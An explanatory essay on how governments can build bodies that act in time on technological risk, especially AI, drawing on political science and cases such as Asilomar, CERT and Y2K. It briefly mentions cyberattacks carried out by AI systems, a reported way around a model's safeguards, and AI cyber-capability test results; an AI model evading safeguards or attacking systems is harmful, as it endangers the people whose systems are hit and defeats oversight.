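# Building Public Institutions That Can Act in Time on Technological Risk

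## What a public body needs in order to act in time

Most industrial countries have public bodies to stop technologies from injuring people. A medicines regulator can refuse to let a drug onto the market, and an aviation authority can ground a type of aircraft. Since 2023, several governments have added bodies for artificial intelligence (AI), including the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). All of these bodies have to notice a warning, which is usually vague, work out whether it is serious, find a legal basis for acting, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. If that takes too long, the harm happens first and the body can only investigate it.

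A public body's *mandate* is what the law assigns it to do, and for what purpose. A *power* is a specific act the law lets it perform, such as demanding documents, testing a product or halting its sale. A body can have a very broad mandate but almost no powers, so it may recognise a danger and be able only to write to the minister about it.

### The plumbing of governance

Some writers call the arrangements that turn a warning into an action the "plumbing" of governance, a metaphor that owes much to the economist Esther Duflo. In *The Economist as Plumber*, Duflo (2017) compares the scientist, who supplies general principles, and the engineer, who designs a machine for a particular setting, with the plumber, who installs the machine, watches what happens and tinkers. Part of the plumber's work is what she calls the layout of the pipes, such as how money gets from one place to another or which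 official signs off on which decision. She thinks these details often determine whether a policy works, although policy makers tend to treat them as purely mechanical.

Duflo's best example comes from the Indian state of Bihar. A village council that needed money for a public employment scheme used to send a request to the next tier of government. That tier ratified it and passed it to the district, which ratified it again and entered it in the payment system. A reform let the council enter an invoice in the system itself, naming the people it had hired. Duflo and her colleagues compared 1,000 local governments under the new system with 2,000 under the old one. Spending on the scheme fell by about 22 percent, with no apparent change in the number of days people worked, and the records seem to have contained fewer invented workers. The official who designed the reform had a different aim,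 which was to make money arrive predictably. He did not achieve it, because the central government cut off Bihar's funds a few days after the launch.

A second case of Duflo's is closer to the regulation of a dangerous technology than the payment scheme, whose 22 percent result is not evidence about regulators. In the state of Gujarat, each factory with high pollution potential had to choose and pay a private auditor to measure its emissions. Auditors were subject to rules on qualifications and caseloads, and dishonest ones risked losing their certification. Their readings nevertheless bunched just below the legal limit, and the bunching vanished when the researchers sent independent teams to measure again. The regulator had a mandate and a steady supply of reports, but the reports were close to worthless because the factories paid for them.

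AI policy has so far produced more principles than ways to carry them out. The Atlantic Council's *Want AI you can trust?* (2026), an opinion piece, lists the declarations and codes that governments and international organisations have issued and asks who is responsible for making them work. The same gap can appear in a proposal for binding law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) goes clause by clause through OpenAI's proposed framework for regulating the most advanced models. The framework is most detailed on structural matters, above all on overriding other law. It gives much less detail on how anyone would measure a model, where the thresholds would lie, and which organisations would do the assessing, although every obligation in the framework depends on these.

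### Legal forms, rules and orders

Public bodies come in three main legal forms. A *ministry* is a department under a politician in the government, and its officials act in that politician's name. It has direct access to money and to the cabinet, so it can move quickly when the minister wants to, but the same minister may also be responsible for helping the industry grow. An *agency under a minister*, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration in the Department of Transportation, has its own head and staff and usually its own statute, while the minister keeps some control over appointments, budget or policy. An *independent commission*, such as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, has several members who serve fixed terms and decide by vote, and no minister can dictate the result. A commission is better protected from a minister with personal ties to the industry, but it can stall when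 seats are vacant.

A body's title is a poor guide to its form. UK AISI is called an "institute", but it sits inside a ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The form determines who has to agree before the body can act, and any person or body whose refusal is enough to stop a decision is a *veto point*. *Foundations for the future* (Stix, 2021) points out that institutions are difficult to change once they exist, and that governments in a sudden crisis often draw on the institutions and legal texts they already have, since that can be quicker than developing new ones. A government may well have to handle a crisis with an arrangement that somebody chose for convenience years earlier.

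Whatever its form, a public body may act by general rule or by order. A *general rule* binds everyone in a class from some future date. It might require all makers of a certain type of model to test it before release. The body normally publishes a draft, invites comments and gives reasons, and it may have to defend the rule in court. An *order* binds a named party on particular facts, for example by requiring a company to stop selling a product. The company usually has a right to notice and a chance to answer before the order takes effect or, in an emergency, soon afterwards. An order is generally faster because it concerns one set of facts, but the body can issue one only if an existing law gives it the power. The order also does not bind the company's competitors, even when they sell much the same product. Agencies that find rulemaking too slow may come to rely on guidance and case-by-case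 enforcement, and Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, objects that this makes it harder for the public to see what the law is.

A recent US case shows that a government can issue an order quickly, though doing so may settle little. *America Is Improvising Its Way Through AI Governance* (Bailey, 2026) recounts that the AI company Anthropic released Mythos 5 and a restricted consumer version, Fable 5, in early June 2026. Days later, the US administration ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals immediately. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the models from everyone. The government later lifted the restriction, but Bailey writes that by mid-July it had still not officially explained why it imposed or lifted the order. Unnamed officials pointed to a way around Fable's safeguards, a weakness that Bailey says also existed in less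 capable models that had been on the market since October 2025.

Bailey's article is an opinion piece, and the government may have had reasons it could not publish. But by his account, nobody had asked the practical question of whether the company could carry out the order as written. His list of what was missing would be useful to any such body: who decides, on what evidence, with what notice, and with what recourse for the firm.

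### Why action tends to come late

Two ideas dominate explanations of why governments act late on new technology, and writers often conflate them. One is the *Collingridge dilemma*, which David Collingridge set out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, society could still change its course, but nobody can foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the bad effects are plain, firms, jobs and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is very hard. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) reproduces the passage where Collingridge calls this the "dilemma of control".

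*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines the *pacing problem* as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts AI systems, which improve significantly from month to month, with major legislation, which typically takes years. It gives the example of some current rules that decide which models need extra precautions by how much computing power was used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers, after training is over, so a threshold based on training may miss these improvements.

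The difference matters because the remedies differ. A parliament that could pass laws quickly enough would have solved the pacing problem, but it would still not know what those laws should require.

Technologies can sometimes be controlled in time, although Collingridge's claim, taken literally, implies that they never can. In *Social Control of Technological Risks*, Parson (2016) restates the dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control, where control takes technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support. He looks for cases in which strength in one made up for a shortage of the other. Civil aviation and nuclear power are complex systems whose rare, severe failures are hard to predict. But the danger lies in a limited number of facilities or in standardised aircraft, competent organisations run them, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle.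 Engineers could therefore build in many layers of precaution without understanding every way the system might fail. In the early 1970s, when biologists first learned to splice DNA from different organisms, researchers paused the work while experts assessed the danger, then resumed it under tighter laboratory rules. Parson admits this last case may have been luck.

He is less optimistic about technologies with many uses and no clear boundary, and he includes AI among them. Regulators know where reactors are, but the danger from a general-purpose technology depends on what people choose to do with it, so a control on the technology itself may restrict harmless uses and miss harmful ones. He proposes accepting some controls before the knowledge is complete, making them easy to tighten or loosen, and leaving more of the detail to technically competent bodies. He concedes that this shifts some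 authority away from elected institutions.

Dickinson argues against legislating early because legislators cannot forecast a technology, so early statutes tend to lock in bad guesses and protect large incumbents. He argues that courts do better by applying general law on fraud, injury and contract. His case study is the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Congress wrote it to target hackers who broke into sensitive systems, then widened it in 1996 to cover practically any computer connected to the internet. Some courts then applied it to employees who broke their employer's computer-use policy. The Supreme Court rejected that reading only in 2021, by six votes to three.

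This is a fair warning about vague statutes, but it applies less to a body that can revise its own decisions. The 1986 Act had no such body, so the correction had to wait for the right lawsuit. Damages are also a weak remedy when the harm is irreversible or larger than the defendant can pay. The disagreement is about which mistakes are worse, and someone who expects most technological harms to be modest and repairable will side with Dickinson.

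### The five parts of response time

*Response time* is the time from the first sign of a danger to effective action, and it has five parts. Detection lasts from the first sign until the body notices it. Assessment means finding out how serious the danger is. Obtaining authority means getting the legal power to act from parliament, a minister or a court. The fourth part is the decision, and the fifth is its execution, which ends when the product is off the market or the fault is repaired.

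The figures below are invented. They describe an imaginary body that learns of a dangerous product and has no power to stop its sale.

| Step | Days at the start (invented) | Decision in half the time | Authority held beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Assessment | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Obtaining authority | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| Decision | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Execution | 10 | 10 | 10 |
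| **Total** | **240** | **230** | **120** |

In this example, holding the authority beforehand saves 120 days, half of the total. Halving the decision step saves 10 days, and even an instant decision would save only 20, though a reformer who watches the committee argue for three weeks will naturally want to speed it up.

The example slightly overstates the benefit of the second reform because it assumes that each step starts only after the previous one ends. If the body instead asks for authority on the day it notices the danger, it can do its 30-day assessment during the 120-day wait. The total then falls to 210 days, and holding the authority beforehand saves 90 days instead of 120, which is still far more than any change to the decision step could save.

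The 120 days are still needed, but they come earlier, because legislators have to pass the law before anyone knows exactly what the danger will be. This raises Collingridge's dilemma again, since a power granted in advance has to be broad enough to cover a surprise and narrow enough for a legislature to accept. The think tank Chatham House similarly argues for preparing international protocols before an AI crisis because improvising everything would probably take too long, though it admits that states would still need the political will to use them. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) likewise recommends that governments build capacity now and avoid overregulating in the short term.

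### When the technology moves during the response

The 240 days matter more because the technology is advancing. UK AISI tracks AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete on its own at a given success rate, measured by the time a human expert would need for them. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AISI, 2026) puts the doubling time for this length at 4.2 months since late 2024, based on software-task measurements by METR, a research non-profit. The doubling time is 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview, a recent Anthropic model, is included.

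If something doubles every *d* days, it grows by a factor of 2 to the power *t*/*d* over *t* days. With a doubling time of four months, or about 120 days, task length after a 240-day response is four times what it was at the first sign of danger. After a 120-day response, it is twice as long. The doubling time is uncertain. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated it at 4.7 months for cyber tasks, so task length would grow by a factor of a little over three in 240 days. Three months earlier, its estimate was 8 months, so task length would only double in that time. The estimate changed substantially in less time than the imaginary body needs to act once.

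The evidence also goes out of date. In the invented example, the assessment is finished on day 90 and the action takes effect on day 240. Task length grows by a factor of about 2.4 in those 150 days, so officials would be acting on evidence about a considerably weaker technology. If they already had the authority to act, the action would take effect only 30 days after the assessment was finished, and task length would grow by a factor of about 1.2.

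Task length measures human working time, not harm, so these results don't show that harm grows fourfold in 240 days. UK AISI also warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily completes others that people find hard. The institute's main cyber tests are self-contained exercises that cover only some of the skills a real attack requires. It has human timings for just over a third of them and relies on expert estimates for the rest, and only six take eight hours or more. The institute also ran the models on simulated company networks, where a newer version of Mythos Preview completed one attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a harder one in 3 of 10. Those networks were small and undefended, and the attacker started inside them. However, the institute also caps how much text a model may process on each task, and says that this understates what the models can do.

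Harm also depends on things that no model test can measure, such as who gets access to the model and what they want. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Harm may not rise steadily with skill, because a model that can carry out nine-tenths of an attack may do no damage on its own, while a slightly better one may do a great deal.

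## Why such bodies are seldom built before harm is done

A government can respond much sooner if it already has the legal authority to act, but a legislature has to grant that authority while the danger is still a forecast. Legislatures have usually waited until harm was done. In 1938 the United States began requiring drug makers to show that new medicines were safe, a year after a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about a hundred people. According to AP's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), Maxwell Frost, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, predicted much the same for AI at a roundtable in Congress in April 2026. He said he had no faith in the institution to set sensible limits, "and then we fast forward ten years, and the house is on fire".

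Political scientists and economists have several explanations for this. They overlap, and a single bill can run into all of them.

### Few firms pay and many people benefit

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that large groups are bad at defending interests their members share. Suppose a safety rule would cost five firms $100 million each and spare 300 million people an average loss of $10. The rule would save the public $3 billion and cost the firms $500 million, so it is worth having. But each firm has ten million times as much at stake as the average person, so it will pay for lawyers and lobbyists. A citizen who spent an afternoon supporting the rule would give up more than $10 worth of time, and could get the same benefit without helping if other people did the work.

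James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), sorted policies by whether their costs and benefits fall on a few people or on many. A safety agency imposes costs on a few and spreads its benefits among many. Wilson thought such laws need an entrepreneur, meaning a campaigner, journalist or legislator who takes up the cause of people with no organisation of their own, and that a scandal usually helps. Ralph Nader played this role for car safety. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee in March 1966, and Congress passed a federal car-safety law that September.

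A handful of companies make the most advanced AI models, and Olson expected groups of this sort to organise easily. *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, an article in the left-wing outlet Truthout, describes Leading the Future, a political fund that AI executives and investors endowed with $100 million. The fund spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, when he ran for Congress in 2026. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House study (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), cites an estimate that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by over half in four years, to $175 million in 2025.

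Olson's account explains opposition to burdensome rules better than it explains the absence of undemanding ones. Under President Biden, the US Commerce Department proposed that developers of the most advanced models report their safety-test results and security measures to it. According to Winter and Bullock, about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months, and none of them objected to the basic idea during the public consultation. Some conservatives objected to the proposal's legal basis, a statute on defence production. The government abandoned the proposal after President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. Lobbying by the companies doesn't seem to have been the cause.

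### Voters reward relief

Voters also give governments little credit for preparing for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra examined US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They compared changes in each county's vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on disaster relief and preparedness, allowing for the damage the county had suffered. Voters rewarded relief spending but not preparedness spending, although Healy and Malhotra estimate that $1 spent on preparedness saves about $15 in future damage.

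A president who spends $1 million on preparedness prevents about $15 million of damage but wins no measurable votes. Spending the same amount on relief after a disaster does win votes.

The $15 figure may be too high if the statistical controls don't fully account for where the money went. Much preparedness money goes to places that have just had a disaster, and such places often suffer less damage in the following years even without it. Floods and storms also recur often enough to leave a long record, which doesn't exist for a technology that hasn't yet caused a disaster, so the 15-to-1 ratio can't be used to estimate what an AI agency would save. The finding about votes is more likely to apply to AI, because a prevented accident is at least as hard to see in software as on a flood plain.

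### Opponents help to write the statute

In *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989), Terry Moe argued that opponents who cannot stop an agency from being created will bargain over its design, and that they want a design that works badly. One of his cases is the 1970 US workplace safety law. Trade unions wanted the Labor Department to do the whole job, while business groups wanted the functions split up. Under the compromise, the Labor Department writes and enforces the rules, a research institute in a different department supplies the science, and a separate commission hears employers' challenges to penalties. Each part is defensible on grounds of fairness or expertise, but together they give an employer who dislikes a rule several places to fight it.

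Moe thought an agency's supporters also damage it. They know they will lose an election some day, so they write deadlines, procedures and detailed duties into the statute to bind whoever governs next. These rules make the agency harder to sabotage but slower to adapt.

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast described a related motive in *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987). Legislators cannot watch every decision an agency makes, and punishing it afterwards is difficult. It is easier to require the agency to announce its plans, take comments, publish its evidence and face lawsuits. The groups that legislators care about then hear of a decision early enough to complain, and the agency cannot present Congress with one that is already final. Legislators can also determine in advance who usually wins by choosing who bears the burden of proof. US law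 makes a drug company prove that its medicine is safe and effective before sale, but the 1976 chemicals law largely left it to the government to prove that a chemical was dangerous.

On this view, some of an agency's slowness is deliberate, and a reformer who proposes to remove a procedure is asking legislators to give up some control. The argument fits the United States best, because a bill normally needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president. A British government with a solid majority can pass more or less the statute it wants, though the next government can repeal it just as easily.

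### Whoever holds the subject already

Existing government departments, as well as industry, can weaken a new body. *Flawed by Design* (1999), Amy Zegart's study of the founding of three US national security bodies, found this in a field with few organised interest groups. After the Second World War, the Navy feared losing its aircraft and the Marine Corps under a unified command. The law of 1947 therefore created a Joint Chiefs of Staff without a chairman, in which each service could protect its own interests. Congress did not give the chairman substantial authority until 1986. The same law founded the Central Intelligence Agency, but let other departments keep their own intelligence services and gave the agency no police powers. The third body, the National Security Council, proved more useful to presidents, largely because they could reshape its staff without anyone's approval.

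Something similar has happened with AI in the House of Representatives. A committee's *jurisdiction* is the set of subjects on which it handles bills, and AI touches many subjects. In February 2024 the leaders of both parties set up a 24-member task force that would write a report but no legislation, according to GZERO Media's *House launches bipartisan AI task force*. The task force consulted the committees with jurisdiction and delivered its report in December, according to *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024), from Hakeem Jeffries's office. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who had led the task force, then pushed for a select committee, a special committee for one subject. He told Axios (2025) that existing committees were pushing back because they thought he wanted to take their jurisdiction, but he denied wanting to.

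MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts* reports that Speaker Mike Johnson declined to reconvene even the task force. In December 2025, House Democrats launched their own commission. *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025), from Zoe Lofgren's office, lists the top Democrats on the science committee and the energy and commerce committee among the commission's co-chairs.

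The question came up again when the Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. Jeffries, who is due to become speaker in January, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions. The roundup doesn't name them, so it is hard to tell how many object. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had backed a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the vote for party leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

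A cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus did form that month, with more than two dozen members who plan to look into AI incidents and inform Congress. A caucus has no power over bills, so no committee loses power to it. The same was true of the task force and the Democratic commission.

Committee leaders may have better reasons for keeping oversight divided than protecting their own power. Their staff know the energy, banking and health laws that AI will affect. A single committee can also grow too close to the industry it oversees. From 1946, one joint committee controlled nearly all atomic energy legislation, and it became a devoted promoter of nuclear power. Congress abolished it in 1977. But divided oversight also causes problems that may persist even after a catastrophe. The 9/11 Commission counted 88 committees and subcommittees that oversaw the new Department of Homeland Security,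 and asked Congress to consolidate them. The House created a permanent homeland security committee in 2005, but older committees kept much of their jurisdiction.

### Long stillness, then sudden change

In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993), Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones offered an explanation for why agencies exist despite so many obstacles. They called the pattern *punctuated equilibrium*, a term borrowed from the study of fossils. A legislature can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so it leaves the rest to specialists in a committee, an agency and the affected industry, who broadly agree and change policy in small steps. When an event or a new way of seeing the subject brings in outsiders, other committees claim a role, the press keeps covering it, and proposals that had been stuck for years move within months.

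In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Watney expects one or more such moments in AI policy in the coming years. His examples include the Soviet launch of the satellite Sputnik on 4 October 1957 and the attacks of 11 September 2001. He has a stake in the conclusion because he is building a team at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, to strengthen the institutions that will deal with advanced AI.

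| Event | Response | Days after the event | What existed beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik | Advanced Research Projects Agency, now DARPA | 126 | A Defense Department that could set it up by directive |
| Sputnik | NASA's founding statute | 298 | An aeronautics research agency dating from 1915 |
| Sputnik | National Defense Education Act | 333 | Years of failed bills for federal aid to education |
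| 2001 attacks | PATRIOT Act | 45 | Surveillance powers the Justice Department had already sought |
| 2001 attacks | Homeland Security Act | 440 | Some 22 agencies to merge, and a commission's proposal from early 2001 |

In each case the government adapted something it already had, and people who had a proposal ready were able to advance it, even though they had a different purpose. Supporters of school funding, for example, got their law passed by tying it to defence. Watney warns that without prepared ideas, legislators will turn to symbolic laws, rules written by the industry, or "whatever random provisions happen to be lying around".

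The theory does not predict when a punctuation will come or which shock will bring it, though one is easy to spot afterwards. Late 2026 in the United States is a fair test. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats asked the speaker in September to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* cited a November exit poll in which 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. One newly elected senator wants an independent technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the drug regulator. Yet in December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still predicted an uphill battle, because lawmaking is slow and President Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. So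 far the government has produced only a voluntary accord with the companies. Attention has jumped, but much of the increase followed unauthorised cyberattacks by AI systems, so it too came after some harm.

### Capacity first, restrictions later

If the moment for legislation is unpredictable and short, governments should do the slow work beforehand, as Winter and Bullock argue in the essay *Radical Optionality*. They assume that AI may transform society on the scale of the industrial revolution within ten years, that nobody can yet say what its dangers and benefits will be, that a technology with such military uses will end up under some government oversight, and that competent oversight takes years to build. If all four assumptions hold, strict rules written today would be guesses, but governments that wait for certainty would have to improvise. So governments should gather information,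 test models and hire experts now, and leave most restrictions until the evidence supports them.

Winter and Bullock's best evidence against early rules is California's failed bill SB 1047. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which was a reasonable threshold in the summer of 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model, and the final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. If the governor had not vetoed the bill, the legislature would have had to pass another act to change the threshold. Winter and Bullock want a regulator to define which models are covered, because it can revise a definition much faster.

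The essay also argues that governments should spend almost without limit on such preparation, on the grounds that even a 5 percent chance of helping would justify a measure many times over. But when the possible benefit is that large, nearly every measure passes this test, so it does not help a finance ministry choose between them. The argument also depends on the first assumption, which the essay does not try to defend.

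Watney agrees about options but cares more about the surrounding network of people and organisations. He wants auditors, investigators and research groups outside government, which the state could later absorb if needed, and coalitions in both parties so that a new administration doesn't dismantle what the last one built. One of his more modest proposals is to give the US Commerce Department's centre for testing AI models, then called CAISI, about $84 million a year, enough to carry out all its tasks under the administration's own AI plan.

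The slowest step in the invented 240-day response is obtaining authority, which capacity alone would not speed up. Even if good testing and reporting cut the time for detection and assessment to zero, the response would still take 150 days, most of them spent on that step. Winter and Bullock deliberately leave a large expansion of emergency powers off their list because they fear abuse. They favour rules that take effect only when a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance, is met. Such a rule could supply the authority early, but somebody would first have to get it through a legislature.

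Wilkinson and colleagues want AI safety and security institutes to have formal crisis mandates with triggers set beforehand, under democratic control. They studied past crises and concluded that responses work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and finance ministries could act within their existing structures, and governments could coordinate through the G20. When the WannaCry ransomware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day in May 2017, the UK's new National Cyber Security Centre had enough technical standing to coordinate the British response. Internationally, no body had jurisdiction, and little changed.

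The conclusion is plausible, but the study's three main cases cannot establish it. The World Health Organization already had rules and an emergency committee in 2020, yet governments still responded to COVID-19 in their own ways. Banking had many regulators before 2008, and they did not prevent the crash. Microsoft had issued a repair two months before the WannaCry attack, but many British hospitals had not installed it, and some hospitals shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. An existing institution seems to help when others accept its authority and it can reach those who must act.

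### Decay, abuse and political will

Public capacity tends to deteriorate when nobody uses it. The US government gave out most of the protective masks in its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and had not replaced them when COVID-19 arrived. Healy and Malhotra's findings suggest that voters would not have rewarded it for doing so. Plans also become outdated. Watney recalls that a few years ago AI safety researchers favoured including their own work in training data so that models would understand what people want. Many now favour leaving it out, because the same text can teach a model to evade safeguards. A law based on the earlier advice would have been wrong by the time anyone needed it.

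The best answer is to give the body regular work. A team that tests every major model keeps its skills and notices when its methods stop working. This is a reason to prefer teams with daily work over reserves that wait for a crisis, such as the corps of outside experts that Winter and Bullock suggest calling up in an emergency. Such a reserve would at least need frequent exercises.

The worry about abuse is harder to answer. Winter and Bullock say that most of what they propose, such as reporting rules and testing, does not lend itself to abuse. But the PATRIOT Act's best-known abuse began with a power to collect information. One section let investigators demand business records relevant to a terrorism inquiry, and the National Security Agency used it to gather records of most Americans' telephone calls. The public found out in 2013. Two years later an appeals court held that the statute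 had never authorised the programme, and Congress ended it. The comparison is limited, because reports from a few companies about their models are much less intrusive, but it suggests that a legislature should limit what a body may do with information as carefully as it limits the body's power to issue orders and bans.

Refusing to create new powers does not remove the danger either. Winter and Bullock describe a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to be using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic because of the company's position in a contract negotiation. Those powers already existed, and nobody had designed them with AI in mind.

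Political will is probably the scarcest resource, and much of the evidence for this comes from advocates of early capacity. Winter and Bullock write that hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of advanced models, yet Washington treated a Senate bill to set up a federal testing programme as a gesture with no serious chance of passing. They also note that Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023. Watney blames inertia and low public interest for the missing $84 million. If a measure with no real opponents and a very low cost cannot pass, a better design won't change that. Someone with a limited budget might do more good by persuading legislators than by drafting another institution.

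However, political will and institutional capacity are poor substitutes for each other. A legislature that suddenly favours action can approve money and powers within weeks, but it cannot quickly create a team with two years' experience of testing AI models. Some governments have built such bodies without waiting for a catastrophe, as the UK did in 2023. The research institute LawAI reports that Germany's National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an AI safety institute, about two years after Germany signed a statement in Seoul supporting the development of such institutes.

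## Choosing the kind of body, with four that were set up quickly

A new regulator usually has to wait for a statute, but some bodies have started much sooner because their founders used existing money, contracts or legal authority. Four American examples took different forms: a committee inside a research agency, a technical centre under contract, a temporary office reporting to the president, and an institute that an industry founded to inspect itself. None of them could order a company to withdraw a product or close a plant. They relied on others, such as a funder or an insurer, to apply pressure, and they were weak wherever those others had no leverage.

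| Body | Warning or accident | Start | Who paid | Strongest lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee | Scientists' open letter, 26 July 1974 | Charter on 7 October 1974 | National Institutes of Health | Research grants |
| CERT Coordination Center | Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | December 1988 | Defense Department | Publishing a flaw |
| President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion | A known fault due to strike on 1 January 2000 | 4 February 1998 | Federal budget | Access to the president |
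| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979 | December 1979 | Dues from power companies | Insurance and the opinion of other chief executives |

### A committee inside a research agency

Some of the biologists who first spliced DNA in the early 1970s worried that a common gut bacterium might end up carrying genes from a tumour virus. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford University published a letter in *Science*. They asked colleagues everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, to set up a committee to write safety rules. The committee had a charter 73 days later. This required no new law, because the government could already appoint advisers and attach conditions to its grants.

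In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them biologists, met for four days at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the suspected danger. The NIH committee first met the day after the conference ended, and took another 16 months to turn the conference's statement into usable rules. The guidelines of 23 June 1976 set out four levels of laboratory containment, required weakened bacteria for riskier work, and prohibited a few experiments. A scientist who broke the guidelines could lose NIH money. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he tried a DNA treatment on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval.

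Nearly 23 months passed between the letter and the guidelines, almost three times as long as the hypothetical 240-day response. The committee finished in time only because the scientists had agreed to wait. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the people who ran them mostly knew one another, and many depended on the same funder, so an informal pause held while the committee wrote the rules. If the scientists had not agreed, somebody would have needed the authority to impose a pause.

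NIH could not enforce the guidelines on companies that spent their own money, although many said they would follow them. In 1977 Congress considered bills that would have bound everyone, but passed none. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, used ordinary municipal powers to go further. Its council voted in July 1976 for a three-month halt to the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and in February 1977 it passed an ordinance that covered anyone doing such work in the city.

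Critics also objected that NIH was paying for the research it was supposed to restrain, and that nearly all the members of the first committee were scientists. The government later added members from outside biology. The experiments proved much less dangerous than people had feared, and NIH relaxed the rules within three years. The case therefore provides little evidence of how such a committee would handle a severe danger or a laboratory determined to go ahead.

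### A technical centre under contract

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself across the internet and slowed many computers to a halt. The commonly cited figure of 6,000 infected machines, about a tenth of the network, was a rough guess. University programmers found a fix within a day or two but struggled to distribute it, because many sites had disconnected and nobody had a list of people to phone. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, decided the network needed a permanent point of contact. It gave the job to the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, which already worked for the department under contract, and announced the new Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) in December.

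The team's hub, the CERT Coordination Center, answered calls day and night. When someone reported a flaw, its staff checked it, worked with the manufacturer on a fix and published a warning. They received 132 incident reports in 1989 and 21,756 in 2000. The centre had no enforcement role and kept callers' identities confidential, so a company could report a break-in without risking a fine or publicity. An inspectorate would have found it hard to offer the same assurance.

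But manufacturers could take their time. For years the centre generally held back a warning until a repair existed, and frustrated administrators began to publish flaws themselves on a mailing list called Bugtraq. In October 2000 the centre announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the manufacturer had repaired it. This was a *default rule*, which sets what happens if nobody acts by a deadline. The centre could adopt it because publishing a warning required no legal power.

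The centre had no comparable way to get users to act. On 19 June 2001 it warned of a flaw in Microsoft's web-server software, for which Microsoft had already released a fix. A month later a worm called Code Red used that flaw to infect about 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours. In 2003 the new Department of Homeland Security set up a national response team in partnership with the centre.

### A temporary office with a fixed deadline

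Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan wrote to President Clinton in July 1996, urging him to put one person in charge of the problem. Clinton did so 18 months later, with an executive order that created the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion. He chose John Koskinen to lead it. Koskinen had recently been the senior management official in the White House budget office.

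Koskinen had a small staff and no authority to make a bank or a power company repair anything. The council brought together officials from more than 30 agencies and gave each agency the industries it knew best, so the Energy Department, for example, dealt with electricity. Trade associations then surveyed their members. Companies were reluctant to answer because an admission might later be used in a lawsuit. The administration asked Congress to protect companies' good-faith statements about readiness, and Congress passed the law in October 1998. That month Congress also approved $3.35 billion in emergency money to repair the government's own systems. The council published its final report in March 2000 and closed.

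Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have argued ever since about whether the work was needed. The Commerce Department put total US spending at about $100 billion, of which the federal government spent about $8.5 billion. Countries such as Italy and Russia started late and spent far less, but also had little trouble. In its final report, the council argued that those countries depended less on computers and that late starters could copy repairs that others had worked out. In *The Y2K Scare* (2005), the economist John Quiggin argued that much of the money was wasted and that few officials had any reason to say so at the time.

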